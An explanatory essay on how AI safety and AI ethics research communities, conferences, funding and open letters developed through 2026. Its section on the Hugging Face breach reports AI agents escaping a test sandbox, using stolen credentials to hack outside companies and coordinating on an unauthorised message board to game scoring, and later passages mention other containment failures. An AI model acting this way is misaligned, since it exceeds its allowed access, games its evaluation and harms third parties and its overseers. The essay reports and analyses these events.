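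Sessions in Madrid covered bias, the workplace, patients' rights and the power of AI companies. One paper was a guide to resistance for technology workers, and another reported experimental evidence that people managed by AI tolerate lower pay without losing motivation. A session called "Alignment with Whom?" dealt with whose wishes AI should follow, a question that is easy to overlook when the main worry is whether it will obey anyone.

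*9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), the call for papers for AIES in October 2026, lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" along with worker surveillance, harm to the climate and the refusal to use AI. AIES therefore still covers loss of control, but as part of one topic among about 30. Authors may add a statement on the possible adverse impact of their work, whereas NeurIPS required one in 2020.

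### From FAT/ML to FAccT

FAccT's history began in 2014, when a White House review of "big data" warned that automated decisions could discriminate against people even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas responded that December with a workshop at NeurIPS, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML). They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could be accurate without discriminating, and how to define fairness formally. They also wanted practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complied with a policy.

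The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference a month later had to argue that their problem would matter one day. Hardt and Barocas could point to decisions that computers were already influencing in policing, health care and employment, and to a president's advisers who wanted help. This probably made it easier to attract lawyers and social scientists, who could study real cases.

The first FAT* conference took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to the press release, more than 450 people were expected to attend, and the program included 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won an award for a study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers make it fairer. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues won another for a study of a system that helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,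 screen calls about child mistreatment.

Google, Facebook, the software company H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative paid for the meeting. Two of AIES's sponsors were organisations devoted to threats to human survival, but none of this meeting's sponsors were. Google also owned DeepMind, another AIES sponsor, so some of the money for both conferences came from Google or its subsidiary.

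The conference became part of ACM in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. It received 985 submissions in 2026, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). In their call for papers, the organisers welcomed research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". They used "safe" much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would, as part of a wider concern with harm.

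In June 2023, during FAccT's meeting in Chicago, more than 150 academics and policy practitioners signed a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* notes that it appeared a few weeks after leading researchers and chief executives signed one on the risk of human extinction. The timing suggests that FAccT's community wanted to compete for policymakers' attention. It already had some access to them through Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a signatory who had handled press enquiries for the first FAT* and later advised the White House on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

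### Meetings devoted to safety

Anyone can submit a paper to AIES and FAccT, where anonymous reviewers judge it. Researchers concerned with loss of control have relied more on meetings whose organisers choose the participants. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley funded largely by philanthropic grants, has run the longest series. Its *Past Events* lists eight Alignment Workshops, from one for 80 machine-learning researchers in San Francisco in February 2023 to one in Seoul in July 2026. FAR.AI timed the workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego close to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so it could reach people already travelling to those conferences.

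The workshops consist mainly of talks and discussion and, unlike AIES, do not publish peer-reviewed proceedings. A smaller FAR.AI meeting in April 2024 did lead to a position paper on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods for giving quantitative assurances about what a system will do. FAR.AI also hosts ControlConf, a conference on techniques that would limit the damage from an AI system even if it were trying to subvert them. Other events have introduced technical experts to policymakers and journalists in Washington. FAR.AI does not name the Alignment Workshops' sponsors on its events page, whereas AIES and FAccT both named their 2018 sponsors publicly.

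The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024 with Stuart Russell as president, has tried to bring safety and ethics together. The non-profit is based in Paris and held its first conference there on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the French government's AI Action Summit. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both warned about loss of control, and Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, who were better known for their work on the social effects of AI. Early-career researchers also presented papers. The association ended the meeting with a ten-point appeal for binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research. It announced a second conference in Paris for February 2026. It could become something like a learned society for the field, though a couple of conferences are too few to tell.

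The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. Their organisers invite senior scientists from China and the West, and the participants try to agree on a public statement. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit supported by donations, now runs the series. There have been four statements:

- Near Oxford, in October 2023, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
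- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, for example, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice, in September 2024, they called for international preparations for an AI emergency, and for research into ways of verifying that other countries are keeping their promises.
- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they concentrated on keeping advanced systems under human control, and asked governments to require safety assurances from developers.

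The demands became more practical over time. A rule against self-copying is of limited use if neither side can tell whether the other is obeying it, so the Venice work on verification filled a gap in the Beijing statement. But the scientists spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments. Their agreement is best seen as evidence that experts in rival countries can describe the danger in the same terms. That evidence is weaker because the organisers chose whom to invite, as they had at Asilomar.

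Singapore's government used a similar format for a less contentious purpose. In April 2025, while ICLR was meeting in the city, it hosted more than 100 participants from universities, companies, governments and non-profits to discuss research priorities. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorts the work into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (measuring their risks) and control (monitoring them and intervening after release). This approach aims for defence in depth, so that a later safeguard may catch a problem an earlier one missed.

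The Singapore participants also looked for research that rivals would have a selfish reason to share. For instance, competing aircraft makers all benefit when one of them publishes what it has learned from a crash. This was a sensible way to get Americans and Chinese to sign the same document. Agreement was also easier because a list of research topics does not oblige anyone to slow down, publish test results or spend a particular sum.

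### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured the division between safety and ethics by mapping which researchers write papers together. They used 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields, and when they removed a few of the people responsible for those links from the network, the separation increased sharply.

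Some separation is normal, since researchers tend to work with people who know the same methods. If the two fields were equal in size and people chose their co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would still be within a field. The 80% figure is well above that, but specialists in computer vision and in language might look just as separate. The finding about the 5% is more worrying because it means that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, who may change jobs or lose interest.

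Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what people study. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. Researchers doing a systematic review set the rules for finding and including papers in advance, so that they can't simply pick the ones that suit their argument. The review found a lot of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as how to make them resist adversarial inputs and how to interpret what they are doing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research is much broader than the debate over human extinction, and that equating the two drives away people who care about safety but doubt the more extreme predictions.

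Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's conclusion fits the record of workshops such as SafeML, but it is affected by their choice of mostly peer-reviewed papers. Such a review would tend to miss the web forum posts, company reports and preprints in which researchers who worry about loss of control have published much of their work. The review is persuasive about what journals and conferences publish under the heading of safety, but it is weaker evidence of how the best-funded safety groups spend their time.

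The two studies are compatible. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher may both be trying to find out why a model gave a certain answer, without ever reading each other's papers. The first may want to know whether the model is hiding something, and the second whether it relied on an applicant's race. The separation then wastes effort, because one may be working on a problem the other has already solved.

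### Who pays, and what difference it makes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of how the safety field became so distinct. They trace its founding ideas to the study of threats to human survival and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. They also examined the field's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice, win a prize for a paper and then take a job at a company or policy organisation. At each stage, the people making the decisions would share many of the same assumptions.

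Critics of the field's funding can build a plausible case on this. If most of the money comes from donors who believe that AI could end human civilisation, young researchers have good reason to choose topics that fit that belief. The prize money at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop was one such incentive. Closed meetings add to the problem, because sceptics who are not invited cannot object, and outsiders cannot see whom the organisers turned away.

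Ahmed and colleagues' study describes well how the field recruits and rewards people, but it can't show which research would have been done with different money. The 2015 grants had no known predecessor, so without those donors there would probably have been less research on loss of control, and there is little reason to think the money would have gone to research on discrimination instead. That is a good defence of the early grants. It is less convincing now that governments and large companies also pay for safety research, because a philanthropist who wants to fund neglected questions has more reason to look beyond the original list.

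Researchers in AI ethics have had their own dispute about money, over suspected corporate influence. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that disclosing a paper's funders is not enough to manage a conflict of interest. They wanted FAccT to develop stronger rules and to include activists who could speak directly about harm from algorithms. They also thought the conference had manufactured a consensus, and they wanted it to encourage open disagreement.

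FAccT's organisers accepted at least part of the diagnosis. They say in their sponsorship policy that sponsorship keeps the conference affordable for a wide range of people but raises concerns about its independence. Barocas and Hildebrandt reviewed that policy in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), so Barocas, who had co-founded the FAT/ML workshop, was now helping to decide whose money the conference should take. They also looked at other conferences' policies and could find no sponsorship policy at AIES.

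A donor who fears human extinction may fund too much work on one kind of danger, while a technology company may support fairness research only as long as it doesn't conclude that the company should withdraw a product. An open call for papers and anonymous review offer some protection against both risks, since a sponsor can't easily decide which papers get in. This is the best argument for running at least some safety meetings the way AIES and FAccT are run. Invitation-only meetings are also useful, because employees of competing companies and scientists from rival countries may speak more freely in a small group.

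### An open-source approach to safety

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised an open letter in favour of openness in AI in 2023. The following year it worked with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics on a series called the Columbia Convening. The second meeting, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, was about how openness and safety could support each other. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes six weeks of preparatory work and a one-day meeting, with more than 45 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

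The participants focused on models that anyone can download and modify. Many safety researchers are wary of these models because users can remove the safeguards and a developer can't recall a model once it is public. François, Péran and colleagues argue that openness can also make AI safer. Independent researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, engineers elsewhere can fix faults, and people in different countries can adapt its safeguards to their own languages and customs.

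The working groups drew up a research agenda and a list of open-source tools for each stage of building and releasing a model. They also surveyed content filters, which check what goes into a model and what comes out. They found too few tests in languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. They also found that the people most affected by harm from AI had few ways to influence any of this work.

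Their agenda combined concerns that safety and ethics researchers often treat separately. It was useful both to engineers worried about agents that escape control and to campaigners worried about filters that misread Swahili. It was less helpful on the hardest objection to open models, which is that whoever runs the model can switch off the content filter that protects the public. The meeting was part of the preparations for the AI Action Summit in Paris, so the participants' proposals reached officials there three months later.

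## What have the open letters asked for, and what followed?

Mozilla's letter on openness was one of many open letters, which are public statements with named signatories that ask a stated audience to act. AI researchers have addressed such letters to governments, a university, their own employers and every company building large models. They have come closest to getting what they wanted when they asked one organisation for something it could do immediately. The effect of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the hardest to judge. In that letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the following months, but there is better evidence that the pauses had other causes.

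| Letter | Organiser | Addressee and demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Governments: ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Over 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and many others | No ban by the end of 2025 |
| KAIST boycott, April 2018 | Toby Walsh | KAIST, a South Korean university: promise not to develop such weapons | Over 50 researchers | KAIST promised within a day |
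| Project Maven, April 2018 | Google employees | Google: cancel a military contract and renounce warfare technology | About 3,000 at first | Google let the contract lapse |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies: stop training the largest models for six months | Over 30,000 | No developer paused in response |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Nobody named: make the risk a global priority | Over 350 at launch | No specific action to check |
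| Openness letter, October 2023 | Mozilla and Columbia University | Policymakers: treat openness as a help to safety | Over 1,800 | A series of expert meetings |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Current and former AI company staff | AI companies: let staff speak about risks | 13 | Partial legal protection in California |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Three non-profit and university groups | Governments: agree on forbidden uses and behaviour by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people at launch | No agreement by October 2026 |
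| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody named: prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Over 100,000 | No prohibition |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company employees | US government: support international work on ways to slow development | 1,134 on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI scientists | Companies and governments: isolate risky models and set up an international body | 463 | The European Commission's technology chief said the AI Act was enough |

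### Letters against military uses

The Future of Life Institute released its letter on autonomous weapons at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The signatories feared that such weapons would become cheap and common once a major power developed them, because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials. Terrorists and dictators could then buy them. The signatories also thought military AI could turn the public against the whole field. Horvitz, LeCun and Hassabis all signed, despite their very different views on superintelligence.

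Governments had started discussing the subject at the United Nations in 2014, before the letter, though the letter may have helped to keep the talks going. But the forum in Geneva works by consensus, so any state that wants these weapons can block a treaty.

The KAIST boycotters asked for much less. In February 2018 the university opened a research centre on AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and his co-signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president replied almost immediately that KAIST would not, using their phrase "meaningful human control", and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

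The timing and wording of the promise show that the boycott produced it. Whether the boycott changed KAIST's research is harder to establish, because KAIST's president also said the university had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. A university could easily make this promise, which was far less of a burden than losing contact with leading researchers abroad would have been.

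Google employees asked the company to cancel its part in Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and to adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. Google, which had a commercial reason to resist, did neither in full. It let the contract lapse, and in June 2018 it published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The protest had led to a written rule, which is more lasting than a single decision, but only Google could enforce it, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons.

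Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in 2026, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US military that their own companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of pressing companies to give up ethical limits by making each one fear that a rival would give in. They wanted staff at competing companies to know where the others stood. When Google's employees protested in 2018, they needed to persuade only their own management, but by 2026 a company that refused a contract could expect a competitor to accept it, so employees had reason to organise across companies.

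### Two very different warnings in 2023

The pause letter came out in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. They also asked for public money for safety research and for officials to track large concentrations of computing power.

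"Pause Giant AI Experiments" listed risks including propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation. Bengio, Russell, Selman and Omohundro signed, as did Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some early signatures were false, including LeCun's, so the Future of Life Institute had to check them more carefully.

No developer paused in response. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so the wait for its next major model does not show that it heeded the letter. A year later, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for training larger models.

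A company that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors, and the signatories had no way to make everyone stop together. Bill Gates objected that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought that alignment might take decades to solve and that a six-month pause was far too short.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who by then ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. So did Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter.

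Company heads could sign the May statement without changing anything they were doing. It named no one who had to act, set no deadline and left open whether the best response was to stop building AI, regulate it or build it more carefully. An executive who believed his company was more careful than its rivals could even take the statement as a reason to keep building.

The extinction statement gave useful evidence of what its signatories believed, which the vaguer 2015 letter on research priorities had not. In 2023 the heads of three leading laboratories said publicly that the danger was real. That made it harder for officials to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders, and the British government made the danger a subject of its summit at Bletchley Park that November. But governments had also seen hundreds of millions of people start using chatbots that year, so the statement was at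 most one influence among several.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, approached the first hundred or so signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried*, to test whether they feared runaway machines, as most press coverage suggested. Relatively few of the experts they interviewed were mainly concerned that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival. Many were worried about the speed of competition between companies such as Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and about the use of unreliable systems before anyone understood them well. Many also doubted that a six-month pause would happen, or would do much good if it did.

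The early signatories who were interviewed said they had signed the letter to get attention. If so, the publicity it received is a better measure of its success than the absence of a pause, and journalists and politicians could not safely assume that all 30,000 signatories wanted a moratorium. The interviews cover only those who agreed to talk, and because the letter had already failed to achieve its stated aim, they had a reason to say that the aim was never serious. Even so, their accounts fit what happened in 2015, when people with incompatible beliefs signed the same text.

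### The objection from present harm

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter within days. The letter's organisers had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in support, and the four researchers rejected that use of their work. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made AI sound like an independent force and diverted attention from the companies responsible for it. Those companies, they said, were already exploiting workers, taking people's data without permission and producing text that reproduced prejudice. They wanted rules requiring developers to document their training data and holding them accountable for what their products did.

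Defenders of the letter could reply that its demands included audits, liability for harm caused by AI and ways to identify machine-made content, all of which would help with present problems. A rule that forces a company to test its model and publish the results is useful both to people worried about discrimination and to people worried about extinction.

This answers the point about policy well, but only partly answers the point about attention, because newspapers and ministers can deal with only so many subjects at once. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of that claim in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result makes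 a simple trade-off in public opinion unlikely. It does not show how officials divide their time or donors their money, which was probably the more important concern for researchers in AI ethics.

### The objection from openness

The October 2023 letter addressed another possible effect of the warnings, that governments would come to see powerful models as dangerous and restrict who could publish or download them. François and colleagues record that Mozilla and Columbia timed the letter to coincide with the British summit, and that its signatories called openness "an antidote not a poison". They feared that strict controls would concentrate power in a few companies and stop independent researchers from finding faults. They accepted that people could misuse open models, but pointed out that the same was true of closed ones.

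The usual reply is that nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which matters more as models become more capable. The benefits of outside scrutiny clearly justify the small risk of releasing a model that can do little damage, but one mistaken release of a model that could help to make a biological weapon might cause a disaster. But the signatories' argument about concentrated power does not depend on how capable the models are, and it becomes stronger if only a few companies own the most capable ones.

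The dispute returned in the summer of 2026, when companies signed another letter in favour of open models. Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026). Three days later, it published its own position, warning about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments but saying it had never called for a ban on open models.

### From public warnings to specific rights and limits

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn", several of them anonymously, soon after OpenAI dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set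 up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

In May 2024, after press reports about agreements that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, the company told them it would not enforce the agreements. The letter appeared in June, too late to have caused that decision, although some of its signatories had helped create the pressure for it. In 2025 California passed a law that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law overlaps with the letter's demands, but legislators had other models for protecting whistleblowers.

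In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026. The appeal resembled the earlier Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but it had far more supporters and a deadline that made failure easy to recognise. In October 2026 scientists were still asking governments to create an international body that could oversee the most capable models.

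A month after the red lines appeal, the superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This demand went further than the six-month pause, because the prohibition might never end. The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. The organisers also published a poll in which 64% of respondents agreed with this position and 5% supported the current approach. The poll deserves some caution, because the campaign commissioned it and most people have rarely had to think about the subject.

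By then, many of the people signing statements on AI had no connection with research. Politicians, religious leaders and celebrities signed the superintelligence statement. The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute, an actors' union, a teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed a warning about the economic effects of advanced AI, according to CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A wider coalition probably has more influence over elected politicians, but it is a weaker guide to what AI researchers think, and officials can no longer treat a long list of names as expert advice.

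### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype. They found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further weaknesses to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

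Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as another company the agents hacked.

In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, which differed slightly from early reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

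Either explanation resembles the reward hacking that Amodei, Olah and colleagues described in 2016. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did so to get a good score, or information about how to get one. The breach is therefore evidence for a problem that researchers had previously illustrated with thought experiments and small simulations. It is weaker evidence for the more extreme fears, because Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, and OpenAI was able to shut the prototype down.

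### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published their statement, arguing that companies might soon automate AI research and that systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

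Such tools would have to let each side check that the others were complying. The 2023 pause letter had not solved that problem when it asked companies to stop, and the 2026 signatories wanted governments to solve it before anyone had to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan they did not want a pause. Some journalists missed the distinction. ABC7 Chicago's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN, said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

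The breach made the statement more urgent, but its main idea came earlier. In June, Anthropic had argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI development if the automation of research kept accelerating. The statement uses almost the same words, which suggests that its central demand came from an existing debate and that Anthropic had some influence on it.

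SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of that day's list, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so nearly a quarter withheld their names. Willison gives a total of 1,324 for a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company.

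The signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was against stopping and promised to oppose a permanent pause. They could all support having the option to slow down.

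Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, but then announce that it could help create better commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help against a machine that could rapidly improve itself. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, shared much of his concern but defended the statement. He argued that fewer people would have signed a stronger one, and that its value lay partly in showing how many senior people at rival companies would sign.

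John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, similarly said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who privately wants to slow down may not dare to suggest it until he knows his competitors want the same. A public list of signatories can give him that information even if the government does nothing.

### Did the letter cause the pauses?

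OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. Both companies then held back some of their work, though not because of the letter.

The timing counts against that explanation for OpenAI's first pause. By 30 July, two days after the statement appeared, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI added that over the summer it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent had got past restrictions on its internet access on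 the 20th.

Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The break-ins gave it good reason to stop the activity that led to them, whether or not its employees had signed an open letter.

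The letter is more likely to have influenced a later delay at Anthropic. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next major model (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and was not a response to a particular incident. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

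Amodei signed the July statement and later delayed training, and the simplest explanation is that the same belief led him to do both. He had given his reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. The July statement had not asked any company to slow down alone, and its signatories had said that competition discouraged this, but Anthropic did so, though only for a matter of weeks.

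The letter may have made that decision easier by showing Amodei that many of his employees would support it and that senior people at rival companies shared his concern. No published account of the decision confirms this. OpenAI's leaders moved closer to his position. 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, a report in Russian, describes an essay in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards for the industry.

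The official request was for government support, and a company could endorse it without settling what powers the government should have. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting. As he reads it, the government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a single federal court, the order would expire after 45 days, and states could not use their own powers to halt dangerous models. If Wiblin is right, Anthropic supported the ability to slow development in principle while promoting a law that would make that ability hard to use. A company could reasonably want protection from arbitrary orders, but a 45-day limit would be a serious problem if the danger took longer to fix.

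### What came next

In a September 2026 letter, the main legislators behind three state laws on AI safety called on the companies to work together to pace development until work on alignment and safety could catch up (New York State Assembly, 2026). Employees had asked the government in July to make such coordination possible. Both requests were reasonable, because companies may need the government's help to avoid breaking competition law if they agree among themselves to limit their work, and state legislators have to turn to the companies when they cannot negotiate with foreign governments.

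The next major letter, in October, was more technical. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 experts from 34 countries signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. They asked organisations that build, test or use models capable of cyberattacks to "air-gap" them (isolate them from outside networks) by default. They also wanted an international body to set standards for giving models internet access more safely, and to keep a register, eventually public, of containment failures.

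Companies could start air-gapping immediately, just as KAIST could make its promise immediately, but they would give up more than KAIST did, because a model without internet access is much less useful and harder to test under realistic conditions. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), another Russian-language report, records two unfavourable responses. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, said the AI Act already gave enough protection. LeCun called the incidents engineering failures and said they were not evidence of a threat to human existence.

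LeCun's argument does little to weaken the letter's main demand. If a faulty sandbox let an AI system attack another company, that company was harmed whether or not the incident is evidence of a risk of human extinction, and better containment is ordinary engineering. His objection is more relevant to the proposed international body, since governments are unlikely to create one for a problem that companies can fix themselves.

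Some employees had meanwhile begun to consider steps other than letters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that helps employees who want to organise. The essay argues that companies would have to negotiate if even a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, and that agreements between unions attract less scrutiny under competition law than those between companies. Belfield made the first argument, about scarce talent, in 2020. It weakens if AI automates research, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expect, because a company that can replace its researchers has less reason to listen to them.

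### Do the signatories speak for the field?

The signatories of these letters, like those of 2015, are not a random sample of the field. The number of signatures can also look large when it is a small share of staff. thezvi reports that Andrew Trask calculated that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough because he took the companies' sizes from LinkedIn, and they count sales and office staff who may never have seen the statement. A low percentage doesn't prove opposition, since people who fully agree with the statement may not sign it for fear of losing their jobs.

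Surveys give a better idea of opinion than open letters because researchers can choose whom to ask. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers published at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

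The answers varied considerably with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents about the chance of this happening because people could not control the AI, the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the figures are better read as a sign of serious concern than as careful estimates. They are also uncertain because the response rate was low, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

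The respondents were divided on the speed of development. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38% preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. The extinction statement was therefore closer to mainstream opinion in 2023 than the pause letter, at least among researchers who answered. The survey took place before the incidents of 2026, which could have changed many people's minds.

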